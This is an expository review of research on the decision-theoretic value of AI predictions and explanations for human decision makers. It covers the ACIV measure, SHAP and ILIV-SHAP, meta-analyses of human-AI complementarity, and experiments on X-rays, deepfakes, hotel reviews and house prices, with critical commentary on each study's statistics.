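The shortfall compares the estimate with the one the procedure would have produced if someone had corrected its choices in hindsight, for example by replacing every "take" with "leave" wherever that would have improved the result. The ECE is measured for the predictor that uses both the signal and the decision.

The guarantee has limits. Umbrella payoffs span 100 points, so an ECE of 0.02 allows a shortfall of 4 points, more than the 3 points at stake. The bound also limits only underestimates. A poor decision-only predictor makes the person's decisions seem less informative than they are, which inflates the ACIV. A predictor can also be well calibrated without using the information. One that gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but if both predictors did this, the forecast would appear worthless.

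Guo and colleagues tried three methods of estimating how valuable the features of chest X-ray images are to someone with no other information. The payoff was 1 minus the squared error.

| Method | ECE | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.026 | 0.108 |
| Linear regression | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| Neural network | 0.036 | 0.076 |

Gradient boosting had the lowest calibration error and the highest estimate, which they take as support for the theory. But the other two methods are in the opposite order from what the theory predicts, and the highest estimate is over 40% above the lowest. An ACIV estimated with a single method is therefore more uncertain than its sampling error suggests.

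### Signals that are worth more together

The sky and the forecast provide overlapping information, so each is worth less to someone who has the other. But one signal can also make another more valuable. In the earlier case where carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses only 10 points, the forecast alone has no value. A sky-watcher leaves the umbrella at home on clear days, when the chance of rain is about 6%. A "rain" forecast raises that chance to 20%, above the new 9% threshold for carrying an umbrella. This makes the forecast worth 1.4 points a day to the sky-watcher.

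The extreme version is known in computing as XOR, or "exclusive or". Suppose two people each toss a fair coin out of sight, and the state is whether the coins landed differently. Seeing either coin alone leaves the chance that they differ at 50%, but seeing both reveals the state. A researcher who tested the two signals one at a time would therefore discard both.

Guo and colleagues handle such cases with the Shapley value, the game theory formula that SHAP is based on. It averages what a signal adds over all the orders in which the signals could arrive. With the original payoffs, the forecast adds 17 points if it comes before the sky and 3 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 10. The sky adds 16.5 if it comes first and 2.5 if it comes second, so its value is 9.5. The two values sum to 19.5, the full gain from having both signals. In the XOR case, the coins get equal credit.

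The number of combinations doubles with every additional signal, so the paper also offers a shortcut that starts with the most valuable signal and repeatedly adds the one that contributes most next. The shortcut ranks signals in the same order as the Shapley value if each signal adds less when more signals are already present. XOR violates that condition, and the shortcut would give one coin all the credit and the other none. Guo and colleagues did not see this pattern in the human–AI tasks they examined. Neither method can detect value that a signal has only in combination with one that nobody recorded. Guo and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their 2024 paper on faked videos.

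### Choosing among X-ray models

Guo and colleagues again used chest X-rays from a Boston teaching hospital, this time to test whether AI models could add to doctors' judgement. The state was cardiac dysfunction and the payoff was 1 minus the squared error, as before. They trained five image models on 12,228 X-rays and compared them with the radiologists' written reports on a separate set of 12,229. A rule-based tool labelled each report positive, negative or uncertain, and they used this label as the human decision.

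Every model's predictions contained at least 20% of the available information value that radiologists had not used in their reports. The available value is what an ideal agent could gain from the report labels and all five models' predictions together. The reports also contained information missing from each model's predictions.

The 20% probably includes some information that the radiologists had. A report may say that the heart is slightly enlarged but unchanged since last year, and a label with three possible values loses most of that detail. Radiologists also write reports to describe the image, and nobody had asked these radiologists to predict the blood test results that define the disease here.

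For a hospital choosing between the models, the answer could also depend on the payoffs. Doctors may disagree about how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm, and the same doctor may weigh the two differently for a young patient and an old one. These differences don't matter if one model is more informative than the others for every decision, which is Blackwell's criterion. Nobody can test every payoff function, but Guo and colleagues show that, with two states, it is enough to test a simple family of them, the V-shaped scoring rules.

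Each rule has a threshold μ, the belief at which the best choice switches. For a reported probability d and a state ω of 1 or 0, and for thresholds up to one half, the rule is

S(d, ω) = ½ + ½ × (ω − μ)/(1 − μ) if d is above μ

S(d, ω) = ½ − ½ × (ω − μ)/(1 − μ) otherwise

Thresholds above one half use the mirror image. The rule is called V-shaped because an ideal agent's expected payoff, plotted against its belief, forms a V. The lowest point is at μ, where the two choices are equally good. With μ at one third, acting gains 1 if the event happens and loses ½ if it doesn't, compared with not acting, which are the umbrella payoffs divided by 100. Adding up V-shaped rules with different thresholds and weights can produce every other payoff function for a two-state problem, so a signal that does better at every threshold also does better for every decision.

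At every threshold tested, in steps of 0.01, VisionTransformer added the most to the radiologists' reports and Inception v3 the least. A hospital could therefore prefer VisionTransformer without deciding how much weight to give a missed diagnosis. However, the differences were small and partly matched differences in ordinary accuracy. Inception v3 had an AUC of 0.76, while DenseNet, ResNet and SwinTransformer had 0.77 or 0.78.

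### What people miss in faked videos

In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), participants watched videos, stated how likely it was that AI had manipulated each one, then saw an AI model's estimate and could revise their own. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data with the Brier score as the payoff. They also included seven video features that the original researchers had labelled by hand, such as blurriness, darkness and whether a face flickered.

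| Source | Share of the available information value |
|---|---|
| People alone | about 15% |
| People after seeing the AI's estimate | about 30% |
| AI alone | about 65% |

Copying the AI's estimates would have preserved all their information, so the 30% means that participants combined those estimates with their own in a way that lost more than half of it.

The original study, by contrast, found that people and the model were about equally accurate, and that people with the model's help were more accurate than either alone. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), a later study of deepfakes, reports the original study's accuracy figures as 66% for people, 65% for the model and 73% for the two together. By that measure, people and the model achieved complementary performance.

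Both results can hold, because accuracy scores judgements as stated, while information value measures how much they could help an ideal agent decide. Suppose a model gives every real video a 60% chance of being fake and every fake video a 90% chance. If any estimate above 50% counts as "fake", the model is right only half the time on an even mix, but its estimates separate the two kinds perfectly. The AI's 65% share may also be too high. The model gives each video one fixed estimate, while people's estimates of the same video vary. If the set of videos is small, an ideal agent could learn to recognize individual videos by the AI's exact estimate. Clustering was meant to prevent this kind of memorization in the biopsy example.

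ACIV also shows which cues people overlooked. Information about whether a face flickered added more to people's judgements than to the AI's. In the 2024 analysis by Guo and colleagues, which used Shapley values, flicker was the most underused of the seven features for people and the least underused for the AI. Seeing the AI's estimates helped only slightly, and the amount that the other features could add to people's judgements barely changed. An instruction to look for flicker might help people more than the estimate alone, though neither analysis tested one.

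In contrast, the presence of a person with dark skin would have added more to the AI's estimates than to people's, so people's judgements already reflected it more. The measure can't distinguish a response to skin colour from a response to something that went with it, such as lighting. It also assigns value to any feature that happens to correlate with fakery in a particular collection of videos, whether or not anyone should rely on it.

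### Does ACIV predict who improves?

A measure of unused information would be more useful if people improved most when the measure was high. Guo and colleagues looked for this pattern in existing data from 1,088 participants, who gave 34,783 answers on four kinds of question: the period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and whether a person described by census data earned more than $50,000. Participants answered, saw advice, and answered again. The errors below are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

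| Task | ACIV of the advice | Error alone | Error with advice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.243 | 0.185 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.177 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.196 | 0.162 | 0.034 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that ACIV predicts the improvement. It does for Art and Sarcasm, but Cities has the lowest ACIV of the four tasks and improved more than twice as much as Census. A random ordering of the four tasks would match the order of the improvements at least this well one time in six.

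A simpler measure, the accuracy of the advice minus that of unaided participants, does about as well. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), who collected the data, report both accuracies for their main experiments in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*. The advice was more accurate by 10.9 percentage points in Art, 8.4 in Cities, 6.0 in Sarcasm and 3.0 in Census. Ranking the tasks by this difference also gets just one neighbouring pair wrong, Cities and Sarcasm, whose improvements were nearly equal.

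The data weren't designed for this comparison. The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier human participants, although Guo and colleagues describe it as a classifier's confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues presented it as coming from an AI or from people. Participants in different tasks came from different mixes of countries, and some in the Art task were told that the advice was 65% or 95% accurate instead of 80%. Such differences can change how much people follow advice without changing the information in it.

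The ACIV figures may be too high. An agent with no information can always state a probability of 50%, which gives an expected squared error of 0.25. An ACIV of 0.177 for Art therefore implies that an ideal agent could reduce the error to 0.073 or less, and that agent would have to be right at least 85% of the time. The advice was right about 77% of the time and unaided participants about 66%. Each task had only about 32 questions, and the researchers showed each question's advice either unchanged or shifted up or down by a fixed amount. A flexible predictor could learn which exact values belonged to which question and look up the answer, which no participant could do.

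Cities and Census also differed in how easily people could use the advice. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* analysed a cleaner part of the same data, the 471 American participants who were told that the advice was 80% accurate. In all four tasks, the higher the advice's stated confidence in an answer, the further people moved towards that answer, however sure they had been before. This was a good policy in Cities, where higher confidence almost always went with a higher chance of being right. Census had the most serious exceptions to that pattern. An ideal agent can learn the exceptions, so they count towards ACIV, but they mislead people who move further towards an answer whenever the stated confidence is higher. Cities was the only task in which people with advice outperformed the advice itself.

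## Have explanations of predictions improved decisions?

ACIV can show that a signal contains information people have not used, but only an experiment can show whether they decide better with it. Researchers have now run enough experiments on AI advice, with and without explanations, to pool the results.

### The average across experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The review covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, which gave 370 effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations. Guo and colleagues cite the review as covering 370 studies, but one experiment often supplied several effect sizes.

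On average, people with AI advice scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone, so there was no complementary performance. The result depended largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that the review discusses, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. When classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

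Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give them less attention. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from comparing experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI models. The review also treats all explanations as one category, so it could miss a kind that helps. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the 0.64 may be too high.

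Most of these experiments gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Participants who never see the correct answers cannot learn how explanations relate to the truth, which an ideal agent knows from the start.

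Among the conditions with explanations, those with feedback scored 0.30 above the better of human and AI, and those without it scored 0.31 below. The 0.30 estimate comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap.

A newer review covers generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, screen and read papers, and pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 of them. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. In the few experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

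The researchers treat that association as a hypothesis because they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. The association may have arisen because explanations gave people useful information, or because they persuaded people to follow an AI that was better than they were. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments that assign explanations at random and record when people follow the AI.

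### Fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had made up the fakes. The AI was a simple classifier that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. It was right on 87% of the test reviews.

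Each group of 80 participants received a different kind of help. Some saw a heatmap, which shaded the ten words with the largest weights but did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive". Others saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one.

| What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
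| The AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Explanations without the AI's answer helped only slightly. Lai and Tan suspect that this small gain came from the three practice reviews. One was a fake that used the word "my" repeatedly, and a participant described looking for the same pattern in later reviews.

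The statement about accuracy was the most effective addition, although it was the same for every review. Even when Lai and Tan falsely told other groups that the AI was only 50% accurate, no better than chance, participants still followed it more often than those who saw no accuracy figure. The effect disappeared when the statement added that the AI was right "5 out of 10 times".

No group came close to the AI's 87% accuracy. According to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed other early studies where explanations helped, the explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI alone would have done better.

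### An AI no better than the participants

Bansal and colleagues therefore designed experiments in which following the AI blindly would gain people little. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases so that the AI's accuracy, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions, was about the same as people's in pilot studies. Participants learned the correct answer after each case. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%.

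One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The other groups also saw explanations, which for the reviews were highlighted words or phrases. Some displays highlighted only the evidence for the AI's answer, and others highlighted evidence for both sides. An "adaptive" version showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. The researchers also tried explanations that one of them had written, in case the automatic ones were poor.

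On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the display also highlighted the evidence for that answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation helped a little when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on this task were easy to see, so participants learned to rely on it less.

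Participants who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, which left little for an explanation to add. The AI made eight mistakes on the 50 beer reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Someone could follow the AI on the other 25, where it was right 96% of the time, and judge the uncertain ones without its help. If they were right on 82% of those, their overall accuracy would be 89%, the same as participants achieved. However, no group saw the AI's answer without its confidence, so the experiments cannot show how much the confidence figure contributed.

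On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the handwritten adaptive explanations rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The participants who saw the explanations were not significantly more accurate.

These results also bear on the case for feedback. The experiments, which gave feedback throughout, are part of the 2024 meta-analysis, and their 11 conditions with explanations could account for nearly half of the 24 effect sizes behind the favourable estimate. But people in these experiments did just as well when they got feedback but no explanation.

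### What was there to gain?

A null result like this one could mean that people ignored useful information or that there was none to use. To distinguish these possibilities, Guo and colleagues use the theoretical value described earlier, R(X) − R(∅), along with two quantities that depend on people. D stands for the decisions people make without the explanation.

- Human-complementary value, R(X) − R(D), is the part of the theoretical value that people's decisions do not already capture.
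- Behavioural value is the difference in average payoff between people who see the explanation and people who do not, preferably measured in a randomized experiment.

In the barometer problem, the theoretical value is 18 points a day. Someone who always follows the forecast already gains 17 of them, so the human-complementary value is 1 point. If the display also gives the reason for each "rain" forecast, and this person then leaves the umbrella at home on half of the low-pressure days, the average payoff rises from −13 to −12.5. The behavioural value is half a point, which is half of the human-complementary value.

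The human-complementary value also splits into two parts. One part, R(D, Z) − R(D), is in the explanation Z and is called the explanation's ACIV. The rest is in the features, and people can gain it only if the explanation helps them read those features better. Hullman recommends calculating both the theoretical value and the human-complementary value before running a full experiment. Calculating the human-complementary value takes only a pilot study in which people decide without explanations.

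Guo and colleagues applied these measures to the data from both sets of experiments. For the hotel reviews, they had to recreate the explanations from Lai and Tan's description. Without explanations, participants' decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. The similar reviews and the heatmaps contained roughly 26% to 39% of the rest. Compared with seeing only the AI's answer, accuracy rose by 0.10 with heatmaps, 0.08 with similar reviews and 0.07 with heatmaps that highlighted randomly chosen words.

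For the beer and book reviews, the explanations contained almost no information that participants' decisions did not already reflect, except when they highlighted the evidence for the AI's answer on book reviews. Changes in accuracy ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. The clearest was a loss of 0.02 on beer reviews when the display highlighted evidence for both sides.

Guo and colleagues say their measures would have predicted the failure on the beer and book reviews. That is plausible, but they calculated the measures after the results were known, and for only two sets of experiments. The two sets also differed in other ways that could produce the same contrast. The hotel-review AI was far better than the participants, while the AI for beer and book reviews was about as good as they were and also displayed its confidence.

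The theoretical value for the hotel reviews may also be an overestimate. If participants' decisions were worth about 0.1, and this was a fifth of the theoretical value, that value was about 0.5. Guessing is right half the time on these reviews, so an ideal agent would have to classify nearly all of them correctly, while the AI classified only 87% correctly. The estimation procedure may have learned to recognize individual reviews, since several people judged each one.

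### Why did random highlights help?

Random highlights give no new information about whether a review is fake to a participant who can read the whole review. Yet they produced a gain about two thirds as large as real heatmaps did.

The likely reason is that the heatmaps made people follow the AI more. Lai and Tan found that participants agreed with the AI on 78.7% of reviews when they saw real heatmaps and on 73.4% when they saw random ones. Both rates were significantly higher than the rate among participants who saw only the AI's answer.

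How much accuracy would come from following the AI more often, without any skill at spotting its mistakes? Someone who agrees with an 87% accurate AI on a random 78.7% of reviews is right on

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 ≈ 71%

of them. Participants with real heatmaps were right on 72.5%. For random heatmaps, the same calculation gives 67%, and participants were right on about 69%. Willingness to follow the AI therefore accounts for nearly all of their accuracy, and recognizing when it was wrong for only a point or two.

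This is consistent with the decision-theoretic account, which limits how much people can gain from a signal but allows for gains that don't come from information in the explanation. Here, much of the unused information was in the AI's answer. Participants who saw only that answer were right 61.9% of the time and could have reached 87% by always accepting it, so anything that made the AI more convincing would have raised their accuracy.

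As in the used-car experiment, though, a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that an explanation informed anyone, because it may only have persuaded people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were. The same persuasion would lower accuracy if the AI were worse than its users, and Bansal and colleagues found that it did so on the cases their AI got wrong. The problem is more serious with language models, which can write far more persuasive explanations than a few shaded words.

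A placebo such as the random heatmap gives a better comparison. The real heatmap added about 3 percentage points of accuracy over the random one. Even that may overstate how much people learned from the highlighted words, because sensible highlights could be more persuasive than random ones.

### A language model in place of human judges

In the test about toxic training data, Guo and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-14B both to write the explanations and to replace the human auditor. For each of the sparse autoencoder's 8,192 patterns, Qwen3-14B read texts that strongly activated the pattern and described in a sentence or two what they had in common. As the auditor, it then read a text, the tested model's continuation and the descriptions of the most important patterns, and answered "yes" or "no".

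| Patterns shown | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The patterns contained more than half of the information missing from the simulated auditor's unaided decisions. Patterns after the third added no information, but accuracy kept rising. The fourth and fifth patterns may have repeated the same information in a form the auditor could use more easily. Guo and colleagues suggest training auditors to use more of the available information.

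The instructions may partly explain the small gains. The auditor had to judge whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which is a different question from whether its training data was toxic. The instructions also did not mention that the text was equally likely to come from either of two models, or explain how the patterns differed between them. By the standard that Hullman and colleagues set for human experiments, this auditor did not have a well-defined decision problem. In addition, only the version with patterns described Qwen3-14B as a security analyst, and that difference alone might shift accuracy by a few points.

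A simulated judge is useful for screening explanations because it can evaluate thousands of cases under every condition at little cost. If the descriptions improve its decisions, they contain something a reader can use. If they don't, people might still do better with them, since an experienced auditor could know what to look for. A simulation also cannot show how much people would trust the descriptions, whether they would read them carefully, or what they would learn over weeks of work. The narrow intervals in the table reflect only variation between texts, because there was only one judge.

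### Do explanations have to let people check the answer?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the experiments with beer and book reviews, explain the disappointing record differently (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). They argue that an explanation helps people and AI achieve complementary performance only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that whether it accurately describes the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant.

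Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI predicts that there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether it is right. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

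Being able to check an AI's answers can make even a very poor AI useful. Suppose someone can sort images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, and the AI is right 10% of the time. If the AI's explanations always reveal whether it is right, the person can accept its correct answers and work out the rest alone. Their accuracy becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

Highlighted words in a product review do not let people check an answer this way. A review may praise many things and still be negative overall, so highlighted praise can make a wrong answer look right. An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is correct, and a person who notices the bad reasoning may reject the answer. No one can check some answers in advance, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime.

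Verification does not have to be complete. Fok and Weld expect that showing 90% of the path would still help, because it leaves little to work out. But if the question is which of three exits is closest, they expect that showing the path to one exit would help little, while showing the shortest paths to all three would be enough.

Fok and Weld support their claim with results from 29 tasks. They judge that explanations allowed verification in five of these, and all five showed complementary performance. In the other 24, either there was no complementary performance or people did as well without the explanations. These results fit the claim perfectly, but Fok and Weld already knew them when they decided which explanations allowed verification. One of the five successes, a trivia study by Feng and Boyd-Graber, also looks doubtful because Bansal and colleagues had listed it among the cases where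 the AI would have done better alone.

Guo and colleagues reply that, in decision-theoretic terms, verifiability covers only explanations that directly reveal the true state. They argue that this leaves out explanations that help through their connections with the features and the prediction, such as highlighting that prompts a doctor to look at the X-ray again.

This reply does not quite fit the maze case. A drawn path proves nothing without the maze underneath it, and an ideal agent who can see the maze learns nothing from the path. The path helps people because following a line takes less effort than searching for one. In Guo and colleagues' terms, it helps people use information that was already in the features. Fok and Weld also accept that an explanation can expose a serious flaw without showing which answer is correct, as when a lung-cancer AI highlights something outside the lung.

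The two accounts therefore agree on most of the evidence. Both imply that highlighting words in a review should give little help to people who can already read the review and see the AI's confidence. In both, whether people relied on an AI appropriately depends on what they could have known when they decided, not on how the case turned out.

They also use different standards of success. Heatmaps on hotel reviews had a behavioural value of 0.10, but Fok and Weld count the same experiment as a failure because people with heatmaps did worse than the AI alone.

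The decision-theoretic account and Fok and Weld disagree most clearly about evidence that changes the odds without settling the answer. In the decision-theoretic account, such evidence has value whenever it can change the best decision. For example, a loan officer could benefit from learning that 30% of similar borrowers defaulted, even though nobody can verify what this borrower will do. Fok and Weld expect explanations to help little in such cases. Bansal and colleagues' experiments provide a partial counterexample. People who saw confidence figures outperformed both the AI and people working alone, even though a confidence figure does not let anyone check an answer. But the AI's answers alone might have produced that result.

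The rational benchmark accounts for what people already know but leaves out effort, so it cannot explain why a drawn path helps and a page of model weights does not. Verifiability explains that difference, but not the role of prior knowledge. An explanation that lets people check answers they would have got right anyway may save time, but it cannot make their decisions more accurate.

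## Does highlighting the AI's complementary information help?

Most of the explanations in these experiments highlighted what had influenced the model's predictions, whether or not people already knew it. In their 2024 analysis of faked videos, Guo and colleagues suggested that explanations could instead highlight signals that people miss. These signals would add a lot to people's judgements but little to the AI's predictions, because its predictions already reflect them. They later developed ILIV-SHAP, a version of the explanation method SHAP that leaves out what people already know.

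### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley value to a single prediction. It starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the inputs of the current case one at a time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order.

Suppose a model estimates the chance of rain from two inputs, the sky and the umbrella forecast, and its estimates are exactly right. This morning the sky is dark and the forecast is "dry".

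| Inputs revealed | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30.0% |
| Dark sky | 56.3% |
| "Dry" forecast | 9.7% |
| Both | 24.3% |

The dark sky raises the prediction by 26.3 percentage points if it comes first and by 14.6 if it comes second, so its SHAP score is the average of the two, +20.4. The forecast lowers the prediction by 20.3 points if it comes first and by 32.0 if it comes second, so its score is −26.1. The two scores add up to the difference between the average prediction of 30.0% and today's 24.3%.

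For a model with m features, write g(A) for the average prediction when only the features in the set A are known. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|A|! × (m − |A| − 1)! / m!] × [g(A and i) − g(A)]

The sum covers every set A that leaves out feature i, and |A| is the number of features in the set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in A come before i. With two features, it is always one half. (The version that Guo and colleagues print sums over all sets of features, but these weights work only for sets without i.)

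The formula does not include any information about the person reading the explanation, so someone who has just looked out of the window sees a large score for the dark sky and learns nothing from it.

### From predictions to payoffs

ILIV-SHAP divides up a different quantity, the amount by which the prediction could improve on people's own decisions. This requires a value for a single prediction, whereas ACIV is an average over all the predictions that a model might make. Guo and colleagues therefore define the instance-level value, or ILIV, of one particular signal value v:

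ILIV(v; D) = (ideal payoff from v and D) − (ideal payoff from D alone)

Both terms are averages over only the cases where the signal's value is v. D again stands for people's decisions. In the second term, the ideal agent doesn't know that the signal's value is v.

The sky-watcher, who takes an umbrella whenever the sky is dark, shows how this works for the forecast alone. Out of 100 days, 62 have a "dry" forecast. An ideal agent who sees only the sky-watcher's decisions would copy them and lose 900 points over those 62 days. If the agent also knew the forecast, it would leave the umbrella at home on all 62 days and lose 600. A "dry" forecast is therefore worth 300 points over the 62 days, or about 4.8 points a day. A "rain" forecast is worth nothing to this person, because it never changes the best choice. Weighting the two daily values by how often each forecast occurs gives 3 points a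 day, which is the forecast's ACIV.

ILIV-SHAP applies the same calculation to the model's prediction and repeats it for each set of inputs, as SHAP does. When the sky is dark and the forecast is "dry", the sky-watcher takes the umbrella, although they would lose 13.5 fewer points on average by leaving it at home.

| Inputs revealed | Average prediction | Best choice, given that the sky-watcher takes the umbrella | Gain |
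|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.0% | Take it | 0 |
| Dark sky | 56.3% | Take it | 0 |
| "Dry" forecast | 9.7% | Leave it | 13.5 |
| Both | 24.3% | Leave it | 13.5 |

In the third row, the ideal agent has a prediction based only on the forecast but can also see that the sky-watcher took an umbrella, which means the sky is dark. Combining the two gives the correct 24.3%, so the agent leaves the umbrella behind.

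Revealing the sky adds nothing, whether it comes before or after the forecast, so its ILIV-SHAP score is zero. The forecast gets all 13.5 points. SHAP had given the two inputs scores of similar size.

Guo and colleagues show that the new scores keep two properties of the old ones. The scores add up to the value of the full prediction minus the value of the average prediction. And if a feature adds more value to one model's prediction than to another's, whichever other features are known, its score for the first model is at least as high as its score for the second.

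A score of 13.5 shows that the forecast is worth attending to, but not whether it makes rain more or less likely. SHAP's plus and minus signs do show this, which is a reason to present the score and the SHAP values together.

Before testing the method on people, Guo and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. They used COMPAS, a dataset of 11,758 defendants with their charges and criminal histories, and took human judgements from an earlier experiment in which laypeople had estimated the same risk. Merging the two datasets left 9,269 defendants. They found that a feature can change the model's prediction a great deal without making it more accurate. SHAP gives such a feature a large score, but ILIV-SHAP does not, because a change that doesn't make the prediction more accurate has no value for the decision.

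### Same inputs, plus a record of past decisions

Like SHAP, ILIV-SHAP explains a new case using only the features of the case and the model. It therefore gives no new information to an ideal agent who already has the features and the prediction. It can help real people only by directing their attention or by changing how much they rely on the model.

ILIV-SHAP also needs a set of past cases with people's decisions and the true outcomes, so unlike SHAP, it can't explain a new model until this record exists. The decisions should come from people who hadn't yet seen the AI's advice, and an organization that already shows the advice to everyone may have no such decisions. Outcomes can also be missing. For example, a bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

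The record also describes people in general, so if most doctors overlook a feature, the method will highlight it even for a doctor who always checks it. Highlights can also go out of date as doctors learn to use the feature without help.

### Guessing house prices

Guo and colleagues tested the highlights in a preregistered experiment, meaning they filed their plan before collecting data. The 421 participants each estimated the sale prices of 12 houses, first alone and then again with advice from an AI.

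The display listed six features of each house. Four were familiar: the year it was built, the number of fireplaces, the number of cars that fit in the garage and the living area above ground. The other two were labeled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y", with values such as 420 and 140, so participants could not tell what the numbers meant.

The two AI models were equally accurate. The first used Features X and Y along with the others, so it had some information that participants lacked. The second used only the familiar features, and its explanations showed a contribution of $0 for both X and Y. Judged by complementary information, the first model should have helped participants more.

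On the second screen, participants saw the model's prediction, their own earlier guess and one of three displays:

- no explanation
- SHAP scores, in dollars, for each feature
- SHAP scores with highlights, chosen by ILIV-SHAP, on the features where the model had complementary information

One of the paper's example screens, for the first model with SHAP scores, shows a prediction of $286,100 for a house that the participant had valued at $160,000. Feature Y added $31,700 to the prediction, more than any other feature. The garage added $17,600, and the single fireplace lowered the prediction by $7,200.

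The researchers measured how much participants' errors fell between the first guess and the second.

| Display | First model (uses X and Y) | Second model (familiar features) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96% | 6.33% |
| SHAP | 5.88% | 6.22% |
| SHAP with highlights | 6.94% | 5.31% |

Advice reduced errors in all six cases. Adding SHAP alone to the prediction did not reduce errors further with either model. With the first model, adding highlights to SHAP increased the reduction by 1.06 percentage points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.002).

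With the second model, the version with highlights did 0.91 points worse than SHAP. This loss is nearly as large as the gain with the first model, so it would be odd to treat the gain as real and dismiss the loss as noise.

Guo and colleagues report in their abstract that ILIV-SHAP leads to "reliably greater reductions in error" than ordinary SHAP, but they have good evidence of this only for the first model. Averaged over both models, the reductions were practically the same: 6.15% with no explanation, 6.05% with SHAP and 6.13% with highlights.

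The paper also concludes that the model with more complementary information helped people more, but the experiment showed this only when the display had highlights. With no explanation or with SHAP alone, participants improved slightly more with the other model, and the overall difference between the two models was not significant (p = 0.555).

The numbers better fit a narrower conclusion, that highlights helped when the model had information people lacked and may have hurt when it didn't. The theory predicts the benefit. But it suggests that highlights would make no difference when the model has little to add, and it doesn't explain why they would make people's second guesses worse.

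### How firm are the statistics?

The significance tests treat every judgement as an independent observation. But one person's 12 judgements are not independent, because some people follow advice readily on every house and others hardly at all. If one group happens to include more people who follow advice readily, the tests can give a significant result even if the display had no effect.

The size of the problem depends on how much participants differ from one another. Suppose each participant saw only one kind of display, and stable differences between participants accounted for a tenth of the variation in improvement. The true margin of error would then be about 1.45 times the one used in the tests, and a p-value of 0.002 would become 0.03 or higher. The result for the first model might still be statistically significant, but it would be much closer to the threshold.

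A regression could deal with repeated judgements, but the one Guo and colleagues print leaves out the most relevant term, the interaction between round and display. They need that term to test whether errors fell more from the first round to the second under some displays than under others. Without it, the regression compares the displays' average errors across both rounds, including guesses participants made before they had seen any display.

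### Why might the highlights have worked?

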